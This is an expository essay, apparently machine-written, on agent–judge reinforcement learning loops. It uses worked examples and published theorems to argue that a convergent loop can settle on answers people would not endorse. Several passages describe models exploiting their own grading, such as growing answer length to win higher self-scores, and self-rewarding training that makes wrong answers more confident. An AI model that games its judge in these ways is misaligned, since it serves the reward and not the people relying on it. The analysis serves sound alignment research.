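# Why a convergent agent–judge training loop need not reward what humans want

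## The training loop and three questions about where it settles

An agent–judge training loop is a way of improving a language model by reinforcement learning. One model, the agent, produces answers, and a judge gives each answer a numerical score. The judge can be a second language model, a scoring model derived from one, or the agent itself in another role. A training algorithm then changes the agent so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In an adaptive loop, developers also keep retraining the judge on the agent's latest answers.

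Judges exist because many tasks have no automatic check. A program can run code against tests or compare a sum with the known result, but it can't do the same for an essay or a piece of advice. In the standard remedy, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to those choices, freeze it, and train the language model against it. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a frozen judge limits training, because once the agent has exhausted the distinctions the judge can make, further training yields no signal. The agent's answers also drift away from the ones on which the judge learned. Updating the judge along with the agent addresses both problems, and it lets each model shape what the other learns next.

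### One round of the loop

Write $\pi$ for the agent's policy, meaning the probability with which it gives each answer $y$ to each prompt $x$. Write $r(x, y)$ for the judge's score, which serves as the agent's reward. Round $t$ then has four steps:

1. The agent answers a batch of prompts, drawing from its current policy $\pi_t$.
2. The judge scores the answers with $r_t$.
3. The training algorithm updates the agent on those scores.
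4. The training algorithm updates the judge on the new answers, together with anything that people have contributed.

As two equations:

$$\pi_{t+1} = A(\pi_t,\, r_t), \qquad r_{t+1} = J(r_t,\, D_t,\, H_t).$$

$A$ and $J$ are the two training procedures, and $D_t$ is the round's answers with their scores. $H_t$ is the human input, such as new labels on some of the answers, and may be empty.

A common choice of $A$ searches for the policy that maximizes expected score minus a penalty for moving far from $\pi_t$. A common choice of $J$ fits the Bradley–Terry model, under which a person chooses answer $y$ over answer $y'$ with probability $1/(1 + e^{\,r(x,y') - r(x,y)})$. Under this model, an answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, and one that scores two points higher has an 88 per cent chance. Fitting the judge means adjusting $r$ so that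 these probabilities match the recorded choices.

Rounds vary widely in length. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) adjusts both models after every 64 prompts, and *ARCO* (2026), a method for multi-step agents, updates policy and evaluator on the same batch of runs. Other developers train a whole new policy before they update the judge again. The equations cover all of these cases, since $t$ can count batches or full training runs.

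Neither equation includes human value, meaning how good an answer is by the standard people would endorse. Human value can affect the loop only through $H_t$ and the models the loop starts from.

### Loops with people in them and loops without

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduced iterated RLHF, in which $H_t$ is never empty. Their judge had become less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of data there. In each round, they trained the best policy they could, asked crowdworkers to choose between pairs of its answers, mixed the new choices with the old ones, and fitted a new judge to train the next policy against. Each round therefore added human judgments of the kind of answer the latest policy was giving.

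In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model as both agent and judge, and used human data only at the start. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of instructions with good replies, and on 1,630 examples of graded replies whose grades agreed with people's rankings. The result, M1, could both answer and grade. For each new prompt, it wrote four candidate answers and graded each one three times on a five-point scale, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Yuan and colleagues averaged the grades, paired the top answer with the bottom one, and discarded ties. They then trained the model to favour the winners using direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. This produced M2, which wrote and graded the training data for M3.

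The agent and judge in this loop share one set of weights, so every change to the agent also changes the judge. $J$ has no grading examples of its own after the start, but it still improved. On held-out answers that people had ranked, its ordering matched theirs for 78.7 per cent of pairs in M1, 80.4 in M2 and 81.7 in M3. GPT-4, an outside evaluator, also favoured each model over its predecessor, and a small blind comparison by the researchers themselves gave a similar result.

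The accuracy figures don't measure how well M3 grades the kind of answer it writes, though, because humans wrote the ranked answers. The average length of the models' own answers more than doubled between M1 and M3, and Yuan and colleagues note a known correlation between length and estimated quality. They ran only three rounds, expected the gains to saturate, and left open whether the model might learn to exploit its own grading.

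The same arrangement has since reached large production models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a model family of up to 1.6 trillion parameters, reports that DeepSeek's engineers dropped the conventional reward model for hard-to-verify tasks. The same network produces answers and grades them using written rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains both skills jointly. The engineers used what they call a minimal set of human annotations, so $H_t$ is small but not empty. They call the resulting scores highly robust but report no measurement to support this.

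Chu and colleagues keep a separate judge and leave the slot empty. One model, the Challenger, writes tasks, and another, the Solver, answers them for a score from the judge. The judge then trains on pairs of answers made inside the loop, which they concede "appears circular". Labelling the pairs with the judge's own scores would risk reinforcing its biases, so they label them by how the answers were produced. The Solver's answer ranks above the Challenger's answer to the same task, and an answer assembled from solved subtasks ranks above one that the Solver wrote in a single pass. On open-ended benchmarks, the method scored 8.0 points higher than the alternatives on average, and it kept improving for at least ten rounds. But the labels rely on two rules of thumb about quality. If an assembled answer is longer than the single-pass one but no better, the judge learns the wrong ranking, and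 $H_t$ contains nothing to correct it.

### Fixed points, convergence and contraction

The agent and the judge together form one combined state, and a training round is a single map from one state to the next. A fixed point is a state that another round leaves unchanged. The loop converges if it approaches a fixed point as the rounds continue.

To illustrate the mechanism, let the state be a single number $x$, which each round replaces with $0.5x + 1$. Starting from 10, the sequence runs 6, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25. Starting from −6, it runs −2, 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75. Both sequences approach 2, which is the fixed point because $0.5 \times 2 + 1 = 2$. The gap between them starts at 16 and halves every round.

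A map that shrinks the gap between any two starting points by a constant factor each round is a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point, and every starting point converges to it. In the example, the factor is $k = 0.5$. It measures the strength of the loop's feedback on itself, which is the fraction of any difference between two states that remains after one round.

Replacing the 1 with a 3 gives the map $0.5x + 3$, which contracts at the same rate but settles at 6. If the correct value is 2, this second loop converges to the wrong answer from any start, just as reliably as the first converges to the right one. A proof of contraction uses only the 0.5, but where the loop settles also depends on the constant.

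A loop that does not contract can diverge, or it can have many fixed points. Under $2x - 2$, the point 2 is still fixed, but a loop that starts anywhere else moves further and further away from it. Under the map that returns $x$, every state is a fixed point, so the loop converges at once to wherever it began.

### Three separate questions

The training loop may never settle. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier algorithms of their type "tank" after some number of batches, and they prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal. The rival methods that Chu and colleagues tested got worse after two rounds. A flat score curve is only weak evidence of settling, because scores can stay flat while the answers keep changing.

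If the loop does settle, we can ask whether it has settled at the best point available by its own measure, and whether that point is what humans want. A toy case shows how the two answers can differ. An agent can write short or long answers, and each round developers refit the judge on whichever kind the agent is writing.

| | Score from a judge fitted on short answers | Score from a judge fitted on long answers | Human value |
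|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Long answers | 5 | 9 | 3 |

An agent that starts with short answers faces a judge that scores them above long ones, 6 to 5, so it has no reason to change. An agent that starts with long answers faces a judge that scores those higher, 9 to 7, so it doesn't change either. Both policies are fixed points, and the loop converges equally fully on either one. On the loop's own measure, which scores each policy with the judge it gives rise to, long answers win, 9 to 6. By human value, short answers win, 8 to 3. The loop that settles on long answers therefore reaches its own optimum but serves people badly, while the loop that settles on short answers misses its own optimum and matches what people want only by luck.

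Some designers already plan for this gap. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, trained agents on household, science and shopping tasks in text simulations. Before each action, the agent writes a short assessment of its own progress. A positive assessment earns 0.1 and a negative one −0.1, while completing the task typically earns 1. Twenty positive assessments in a row would therefore add 2, twice the typical reward for success. Wang and colleagues multiply this internal reward by a weight $w$ (λ in their paper), which stays at zero for the first 40 training steps, climbs to 1 by step 50, and falls back towards zero between steps 70 and 80. They withdraw the internal reward because keeping it would bias the converged policy away from the real objective. They can do this because the simulator can tell whether the agent finished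 the task, a check that an agent writing essays doesn't have.

### What humans want

Human value, $h(x, y)$, is how good answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is by the standard people would endorse. The judge's score ought to track $h$. There are several candidates for this standard. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, separates what a person instructs, intends, prefers and values, and warns that even clearly expressed intentions may be faulty. *Position: Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) draws on his work to distinguish the preferences a person's behaviour reveals from what they would want if rational and informed.

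$h$ is the informed version. For example, a summary of a patient's file may read well but omit the one drug the patient must not take. A rater who sees only the summary may approve it within seconds. With the file open and time to compare, the same rater would reject it, and $h$ follows that second verdict. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes a similar point about clicks, which need not benefit the people who click or reflect their values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues that preferences are informative because people construct them from their values, norms and reasons, but that this makes them proxies for those values and unsuitable as the target itself. On either view, the labels in $H_t$ are evidence about $h$ and can be wrong.

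People also disagree with one another, so a single function $h$ is a simplification. This barely weakens the argument, because a loop that can miss a standard everyone shares can also miss a contested one.

Experimenters need something they can measure, so they often use another model in place of $h$. Asghari and colleagues simulate human choices with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, take their labels from a 7-billion-parameter reward model, far larger than the judges they train. Their judges moved closer to the larger model over successive rounds, with gains that faded after about three. This is evidence that a loop can track an outside standard that supplies labels every round, but the experiment could not test how close that standard is to $h$.

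## What a convergence proof establishes and what it leaves open

A convergence proof rules out cycles and runaway scores in a training loop. It usually also gives a convergence rate, which developers can use to estimate how many rounds they need. If the proof shows that the loop is a contraction, runs from different starting models will end at the same final model, so auditing one covers the others. But the proof doesn't show whether people would want the result of training.

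### Two worlds, one loop

Suppose a loop has no human input, so that $H_t$ is empty in every round. Everything in the loop is fixed: the starting agent and judge, the prompts, the two training procedures and the random seed. One prompt has two possible answers, A and B. On reflection, people would endorse answer A in world A and answer B in world B.

Human value appears in neither of the loop's update equations, so in both worlds the agent writes the same answers, the judge gives them the same scores, and the loop reaches the same limit. If the final policy always gives the same answer, it is wrong in one of the worlds. If it gives A with probability $p$, it is right with probability $p$ in world A and $1-p$ in world B, so in at least one of them it is right no more than half the time.

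This limits what a theorem about such a loop can conclude. If its assumptions concern only the loop itself, such as the size of the updates or the number of samples, they hold in both worlds or in neither. When they hold, the theorem's conclusions must be true in both worlds, so it can't conclude that the final policy does what people want, which is false in one of them. To reach that conclusion, a theorem needs an assumption about human value, such as a bound on the judge's error, and this assumption will fail in one of the two worlds. If people kept providing labels during training, the labels would differ between the worlds and the loop would take a different path in each.

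### What the starting model contributes

An obvious objection to the two-worlds argument is that it changes what people want while holding the starting model fixed, which isn't realistic for many questions. People wrote the text on which a language model is pretrained, and Yuan and colleagues then fine-tuned theirs on several thousand human examples before the loop began. If people wanted different things, such as rude answers, they would have written different text and chosen different replies, so the starting model would be different too.

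I think this reply is right as far as it goes, but it narrows the argument and doesn't defeat it.

The two worlds must now agree on everything people wrote and labelled before training, and differ only in what people would endorse. Such pairs exist wherever the record is incomplete or misleading. Suppose hurried raters favour long answers. After a careful reading, they would still favour long answers in one world but not in the other. The labels are identical in both worlds, and so is any model trained on them.

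So any evidence about human value in the loop's limit has to come from the starting model or from choices that designers wrote into the training procedures, such as the rules of thumb Chu and colleagues used to rank answers. It then matters how much of the starting model's information survives training, and convergence theory presents a dilemma on this point.

A training loop may lose the influence of its starting point, as every contraction does. The map $0.5x + 1$ shrinks a gap of 16 between two runs to less than 0.02 in ten rounds. If the starting number encoded something about what people want, almost none of that information remains, and a stronger contraction removes it sooner.

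Alternatively, different starting models may lead to different limits, possibly a great many. A proof that every run converges doesn't establish which limit a particular run will reach, and whether that limit is any good depends on the starting model. In the extreme case, the map returns $x$ unchanged, so the limit is the starting model itself and is no better or worse.

Real training loops can erase some features of the starting model and preserve others. So when a theorem shows that training overcomes a poor start, we need to check which features the theorem covers.

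### A proof for self-rewarding models

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove what they describe as the first rigorous guarantees for iterative self-rewarding training. $H_t$ is empty in their loop, and the judge is very simple. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it:

$$r_t(x, y) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x).$$

An answer with probability 0.5 scores −0.69, and one with probability 0.01 scores −4.6. Unlike the model in Yuan and colleagues' loop, this one doesn't grade anything against a rubric. Fu and colleagues call the reward stylised, but they cite experiments in which rewards of this kind beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks.

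In each round, the algorithm samples $n$ prompts and draws two answers to each from the current model. It computes the difference in reward between the two answers and fits a new model to these differences, with a penalty for moving away from the current model.

The proof follows a quantity called the policy condition number:

$$\kappa_t = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x) \mid x)}\right].$$

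Here $y_t^*(x)$ is the model's most likely answer to prompt $x$, or its top answer. The condition number is the average over prompts of 1 divided by the top answer's probability. A model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt has a condition number of 1. If the top answer has probability 0.5 on half the prompts and 0.1 on the other half, the condition number is the average of 2 and 10, which is 6. It rises quickly as answers get longer. If every top answer is 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) long and no token has a probability above 0.9, the condition number is at least 37,000.

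Fu and colleagues first show that a single round can fail. For any training algorithm, there is a hard case in which the updated model gives its top answer at most half the time on a share of prompts of at least roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0 \log |\Pi|}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models and the formula omits logarithmic factors. They build the hard case from prompts that rarely come up and have $M$ possible answers each. The starting model gives one answer with probability $2/M$ and each of the others with slightly less than $1/M$. With few samples, no algorithm can reliably find out which answer is on top.

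The threshold of one half matters because of greedy decoding, which builds an answer by choosing the most likely next token at every step. Suppose the most likely answer has probability 0.4 and opens with "Yes", while many different answers that open with "No" share the other 0.6. Greedy decoding starts with "No" and can't produce the most likely answer.

The main theorem covers $T$ rounds. Let $u_T$ be the share of prompts on which the final model gives its top answer with probability $1-\delta$ or less. Then

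$$u_T \;\lesssim\; \frac{B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad B_T = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p_{\min}}} + \sqrt{\kappa_0\,k^{\,T-1}}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{n\,p_{\min}}}.$$

Here $p_{\min}$ ($c$ in the paper) is the lowest probability that any model in the run, on any prompt, assigns to its top answer. The margin $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a top answer and its runner-up, and $\lesssim$ omits constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes that $p_{\min}$ and $\gamma$ are positive, that the candidate models include the exact solution to the optimisation problem, and that the penalty's weight is at most of order $1/\sqrt{n}$.

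Fu and colleagues interpret the first term of $B_T$ as an error floor and the second as the influence of the starting model, which shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. They support this with a contraction argument, deriving an upper bound on the condition number and showing that the bound's distance from a fixed value is multiplied by about $k$ ($q$ in the paper) each round. With 10,000 samples and a $p_{\min}$ of 0.01, $k$ is 1/11.

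The shrinking term matters less than this suggests. Since $p_{\min}$ covers the starting model too, $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/p_{\min}$, and the second term is never larger than the first, even when $T = 1$. The sum $B_T$ therefore lies between $1/\sqrt{p_{\min}}$ and $2/\sqrt{p_{\min}}$ however long training continues, and the bound after one round is at most twice the bound after a thousand. A poor start also lowers $p_{\min}$, which raises the term that doesn't shrink. The theorem bounds the final model's uncertainty but gives little support to the claim that repetition is what overcomes a bad start.

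### What "optimal" means in the theorem

Fu and colleagues call $y_t^*(x)$ the "optimal response", which could easily suggest the best answer. No step of the proof connects it to human preference. Their evaluative terms all have definitions internal to the model:

| Term in the paper | Definition |
|---|---|
| Optimal response | The answer that the current model is most likely to give |
| Performance (in the proof) | The average log-probability of a policy's answers under the previous model |
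| Failure of a single update | A probability of one half or less on the updated model's own top answer |
| Optimal model | The model that maximizes the self-reward minus the penalty |

The two-worlds argument therefore applies. The condition number, $p_{\min}$ and $\gamma$ depend on the sizes of the probabilities and not on which answers have them, so they stay the same if we swap the names of two answers throughout the loop. As a result, the bound is the same whether the model is confidently right or confidently wrong.

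Fu and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference" and serve to make the model internally consistent. They then describe a second stage of efficient statistical learning, but the quantity in the bound is still the probability of the model's own top answer. They also extend the theorem to linear softmax models, a simple class with continuous parameters, and leave full transformers, the architecture of current language models, as an open problem. Extending the theorem to transformers would make it more realistic but wouldn't change what it measures.

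They go further and call the process a "theoretical safeguard against model collapse", in which a flawed starting model amplifies its own biases. A small example shows that their update can cause this amplification.

### The same update with a wrong answer and a right one

Suppose that a prompt has two possible answers, and that the starting model gives the wrong one with probability 0.60 and the right one with probability 0.40. Assume unlimited data, so that each round finds the exact optimum. Fu and colleagues write the penalty's weight $\beta$ in two different ways, which agree when $\beta = 1$. At that value, the new policy maximizes

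$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log \pi_t(y \mid x)] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the current one. The solution is to square every probability and rescale so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)^2}{\sum_{y'} \pi_t(y' \mid x)^2}.$$

In the first round, 0.60 and 0.40 become 0.36 and 0.16. Dividing both by their sum, 0.52, gives 0.69 and 0.31. Two more rounds complete the table:

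| Round | Wrong answer | Right answer (accuracy) | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.04 |

The condition number falls towards its ideal value of 1, as intended, while accuracy falls from 0.40 to 0.04. If the right answer instead starts with probability 0.60, the probabilities change in the same way and the condition number in each round is the same as before, but accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.96. Both runs count as successes under the theorem.

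A weaker penalty speeds this up. In the proof's version of the update, the exponent is $1 + 1/\beta$, and the theorem requires a small $\beta$. With 10,000 samples, $\beta$ would typically be 0.01, which makes the exponent 101. One exact round would then reduce the 0.40 answer's probability to below $10^{-17}$.

Squaring the probabilities never changes the order of the answers, so the most likely answer stays the most likely. After $T$ rounds, each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability raised to the power $2^T$. Sampling whole answers from the starting model at a lower temperature, which makes likely answers even more likely, would give the same distribution without any training. The loop makes the model's existing preferences more extreme but adds no information about which of them are right.

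The dilemma about starting models therefore applies to this loop. The loop preserves the starting model's top-ranked answer to each prompt, however confident the model was in it. With 1,000 prompts and two possible answers to each, there are $2^{1000}$ such limits, one for each combination of answers. The proof's bound for the first round also concerns the probability that the new model assigns to the starting model's top answer. With finite data, sampling error could reverse a near-tie, but it would not tend to favor the answer people want.

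### When sharpening helps

Self-rewarding may still work in practice. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024), on which Fu and colleagues build, defines sharpening as any process that shifts a model towards the responses it scores highest. Sharpening improves a model if those responses also tend to be the best ones. The paper argues that models often have hidden knowledge, meaning that their scores track quality but high-scoring answers are computationally hard to produce. The number of possible long answers is enormous, and choosing one likely token at a time can miss the best of them, as in the "Yes" and "No" example. Training on self-rewards does the search in advance, so the model can later produce high-scoring answers directly.

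We can work out when this pays off. Suppose that each prompt has one right answer, and let $a$ be the share of prompts on which the model's top answer is right. On those prompts, the top answer has an average probability $p$. On the rest, the right answer has an average probability $s$. Accuracy starts at $ap + (1-a)s$ and, under exact sharpening, ends at $a$. The change is

$$a(1-p) - (1-a)s.$$

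Suppose training makes a model always give the answer that was initially its most likely one. If that answer is right on 70 per cent of prompts, where it starts with probability 0.60, and the right answer starts with probability 0.40 on the other prompts, accuracy rises from 0.54 to 0.70. With the same probabilities, if the top answer is right on only 40 per cent of prompts, accuracy falls from 0.48 to 0.40.

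Sharpening can help even a fairly weak model when probability is spread over many answers. Suppose the top answer is right on only a fifth of prompts, with $p = 0.10$ and $s = 0.05$. Sharpening then raises accuracy from 0.06 to 0.20. The model had little chance of giving the right answer before training, so it loses little on the prompts where its top answer is wrong and gains a lot on the others. This is a good reason to expect improvement on many tasks, and Fu and colleagues' theory fits these cases well.

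Although training raises average accuracy from 0.54 to 0.70, it lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.40 to zero on the remaining 30 per cent of prompts. The chance that five sampled answers to one of those prompts include the right one therefore falls from 92 per cent to zero.

Whether $a$ is high enough is an empirical question about a particular model and task. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* accepts that a link between self-reward and performance is not clear in advance, and infers the link from the successes of earlier self-training methods. Those successes are evidence because they were measured by evaluations outside the loop, like the human rankings Yuan and colleagues used to test their judge.

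The shape of the improvement curve is much weaker evidence. Fu and colleagues note that published gains are large in early rounds and then level off, as their theory predicts. But the run that settles on the wrong answer also levels off, because once that answer's probability is close to 1, it has little room to rise.

*Cream*, a paper on stabilising self-rewarding training, notes that nothing guarantees the accuracy of the model's rewards and rankings. It reports that gains in relatively small models, of around 7 billion parameters, may fade after several rounds, possibly because bias accumulates in the rewards. Its method restrains overconfident labels by checking whether rewards agree across rounds. In the paper's experiments, this improved both the consistency of the rewards and alignment performance. Such a check can reduce errors that fluctuate from round to round, but it would not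 catch the wrong answer that started at 0.60, because that answer ranks first in every round. Rewarding the majority answer among many samples also depends on the most common answer being right.

Fu and colleagues' theorem supports a conclusion about human value only if we add a premise about $a$. If people would endorse the starting model's top answer on 90 per cent of prompts, and training preserved those answers while making the model almost certain to give them, the final model would give an endorsed answer about 90 per cent of the time. The theory can help show that training has this effect, but the 90 per cent has to come from people who examine answers to the kinds of prompt the model will face. For long answers, this is difficult before training, because finding the starting model's top answer is the hard search that training is meant to perform. After training, the answer is easy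 to find because the model gives almost nothing else, but by then training has removed most of the alternatives.

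## Stable points that are far from the best by the loop's own measure

A loop can settle at a point that isn't the best available, even by its own measure. The toy loop that kept writing short answers scored 6, where long answers would have scored 9. The theory of performative prediction explains how this happens. It covers predictive models that change the data developers later use to retrain them. A judge whose scores shape the agent's next answers is one such model.

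### Models that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a bank whose model predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default. The bank therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The model has altered the outcome it was predicting. Developers usually respond to shifting data by retraining on the newest batch, but the retrained model then shifts the data again.

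Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from deploying the model. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures the model's error on a data point $z$. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that it produces:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. This is hard to minimise directly, because $\theta$ affects both the predictions and the data that test them. Repeated retraining avoids the difficulty by holding the data fixed in each round:

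$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A fixed point of this procedure is performatively stable, meaning no other model has a lower loss on the data the stable model produces. Another model might still have a lower loss on the data it would itself produce, but retraining never makes that comparison.

Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that neither stability nor optimality implies the other. Stability is much easier to check. A developer can deploy one model, retrain on the resulting data and see whether the model changes. To check optimality, the developer would have to compare the model with every alternative, each on the data its own deployment would produce.

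### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges from any start to a single stable point if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. The constants are as follows ($\beta$ and $\gamma$ have nothing to do with the quantities that had those names in Fu and colleagues' theorem):

- $\varepsilon$, the sensitivity, limits how far the data distribution moves when the parameters move by one unit. The distance between two distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance over which one must carry probability to turn one distribution into the other.
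- $\beta$, the smoothness, limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or a data point move by one unit.
- $\gamma$, the strong convexity, is the least curvature of the loss as a function of the parameters. If $\gamma$ is large, the loss is a steep-sided bowl with a well-defined lowest point.

If the deployed model moves by one unit, the data move by at most $\varepsilon$, which changes the slope of the average loss by at most $\varepsilon\beta$. In a bowl with curvature $\gamma$, that change moves the lowest point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most

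$$k = \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma},$$

and retraining is a contraction whenever $k$ is below 1.

If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may not converge. For example, suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. This problem has a performative optimum, a prediction of exactly one half, but no stable point.

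The theorem compares each model with others on the same data. It establishes how quickly retraining reaches the stable point, but the performative risk there can be anywhere from nearly the lowest possible to the highest.

### A coin that follows the prediction

Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the gap is small. A coin comes in two types, $x = +1$ and $x = -1$. The model puts the probability of heads at $0.5 + \theta x$, and the true probability is $0.5 + (b + \varepsilon\theta)x$, where $b$ ($\mu$ in the paper) is the coin's built-in bias and $\varepsilon$ is how strongly the prediction influences the coin. The loss is the squared error.

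With $b = \varepsilon = 0.2$, retraining replaces $\theta$ with $0.2 + 0.2\theta$. Starting from 0, $\theta$ moves to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, approaching 0.25. At 0.25, the model predicts heads with probability 0.75 for the first type of coin, and that coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, and its risk of 0.1875 comes entirely from the coin's randomness.

A lower risk is available, though. The performative risk works out as

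$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = 0.25 - 0.4\,\theta + 0.6\,\theta^2,$$

which is lowest at $\theta = 0.33$, where it equals 0.1833. The optimal model predicts heads with probability 0.83, while the true probability is 0.77. Its exaggeration makes the coin more predictable, which cuts the loss due to randomness from 0.1875 to 0.1789. The inaccuracy adds back only 0.0044. Here the stable point costs about 2 per cent in risk, which most developers would accept.

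### A loop that converges to the worst model

The gap between the stable point and the best model can be far larger. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. Every data point $z$ equals $\varepsilon$ times the deployed parameter, and the loss is $-\beta\theta z + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\theta^2$. With $\gamma = \beta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.75$, the theorem's condition holds, and each round of retraining multiplies the parameter by 0.75, so it converges to 0 from any starting value.

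On its own data, however, model $\theta$ has a loss of $-0.75\theta^2 + 0.5\theta^2 = -0.25\theta^2$. This is 0 at the stable point and negative everywhere else. If the parameter can range from −10 to 10, the optimal models are at the two ends, with a loss of −25. The gap between the stable point and the optimal models grows without limit as the range widens.

The example becomes clearer next to ordinary squared error. The loss $\tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$ expands to $\tfrac12\theta^2 - \theta z + \tfrac12 z^2$, which is Miller and colleagues' loss plus the term $\tfrac12 z^2$. Since that term doesn't contain $\theta$, it has no effect on which model retraining selects. Under both losses, a loop that starts at 8 passes through the same models:

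| Round | Parameter | Risk under Miller and colleagues' loss | Risk under squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | −16.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 6 | −9.00 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 4.5 | −5.06 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 3.375 | −2.85 | 0.36 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every round improves the model under squared error until it reaches the optimum, but under the other loss the same updates make it worse until it reaches the worst model available. The updates are identical because each retraining step ignores any term in the loss that depends only on the data, even though the model influences the data. A record of how the parameter moved therefore could not distinguish the two cases. This resembles the two-worlds argument, except that the missing information is now about the loop's own loss.

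Miller and colleagues also identify when this reversal can occur. If the sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is at most $\gamma/(2\beta)$, and the data distributions of intermediate models satisfy a further condition, the performative risk is convex, so a search that always moves downhill can find the optimum. Between $\gamma/(2\beta)$ and $\gamma/\beta$, retraining still converges, but the risk may be concave. In the example, these limits are 0.5 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.75.

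### A model that spreads out its own data

Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, find a large gap with ordinary squared error. In their problem, the model changes both the average of the data and their spread:

$$z = (\sigma_0 + \sigma\theta)\,z_0 + \mu_0 + \mu\theta,$$

where $z_0$ is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The loss is half the squared distance between $\theta$ and $z$. Set $\mu = 0.5$ and the other constants to 1. Retraining moves the parameter to the average of the current data, so it replaces $\theta$ with $0.5\theta + 1$. This is the map that illustrated contraction earlier, and it converges to 2.

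At the stable point, 2, the prediction matches the average of the data, but the data have a standard deviation of 3, and the risk is 4.5. At the optimal parameter, −0.4, the prediction misses the average by 1.2, but the standard deviation is only 0.6, and the risk is 0.9. The excess risk at the stable point is the optimal risk multiplied by $\sigma^2/(1-\mu)^2$, which is 4 here. It grows with both the model's influence on the spread and the feedback strength $\mu$.

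The stable model has no systematic error on the data its own deployment produces, so it would pass the natural test of a predictor. The developer would have to deploy a different model to learn that the data could have been much less variable.

### How close the two points must be

Examples like these don't show that stable points are usually poor. Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable point lies within a distance of

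$$\frac{2L\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

of every performative optimum, where $L$ limits how much the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. As the model's influence on the data shrinks, so does this distance. A developer who knows that the feedback is weak can therefore treat a stable model as nearly optimal, and the biased coin fits this description.

The bound is uninformative if it exceeds the distance between the stable point and the farthest model available. In Miller and colleagues' example, with parameters between −10 and 10, $L$ is 10 and the bound is $2 \times 10 \times 0.75 = 15$, while no model lies more than 10 from the stable point. Widening the range doesn't help, because $L$ grows with it. For squared error on unbounded data, $L$ is infinite. It is also infinite in Kabra and Patel's example if the noise is normally distributed, although the convergence theorem still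 covers that case, with $\varepsilon$ about 0.9.

Kabra and Patel prove that the stable point is also the best point for pure mean shifts, in which the model moves the average of the data but not its spread, under a squared-distance loss. This holds however strong the feedback is, as long as retraining contracts. At the stable point, the prediction equals the average, so the only remaining loss comes from the spread, which no choice of model can reduce. The result depends on the form of the loss, since Miller and colleagues' example is also a pure mean shift and has the worst possible stable point.

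An agent–judge loop is unlikely to shift only the mean of the agent's answer distribution. Reinforcement learning changes the variety of the answers as well as their average quality, and Fu and colleagues' self-rewarding loop is designed to narrow the distribution.

Kabra and Patel's remedy is regularisation, an extra penalty in each round of retraining. To move the fixed point to the optimum, they add $\tfrac{c}{2}\theta^2$ to the loss, with the weight ($\lambda^*$ in the paper)

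$$c = \frac{\mu_0}{\theta^*} - (1-\mu), \qquad \theta^* = \frac{(1-\mu)\,\mu_0 - \sigma\sigma_0}{(1-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

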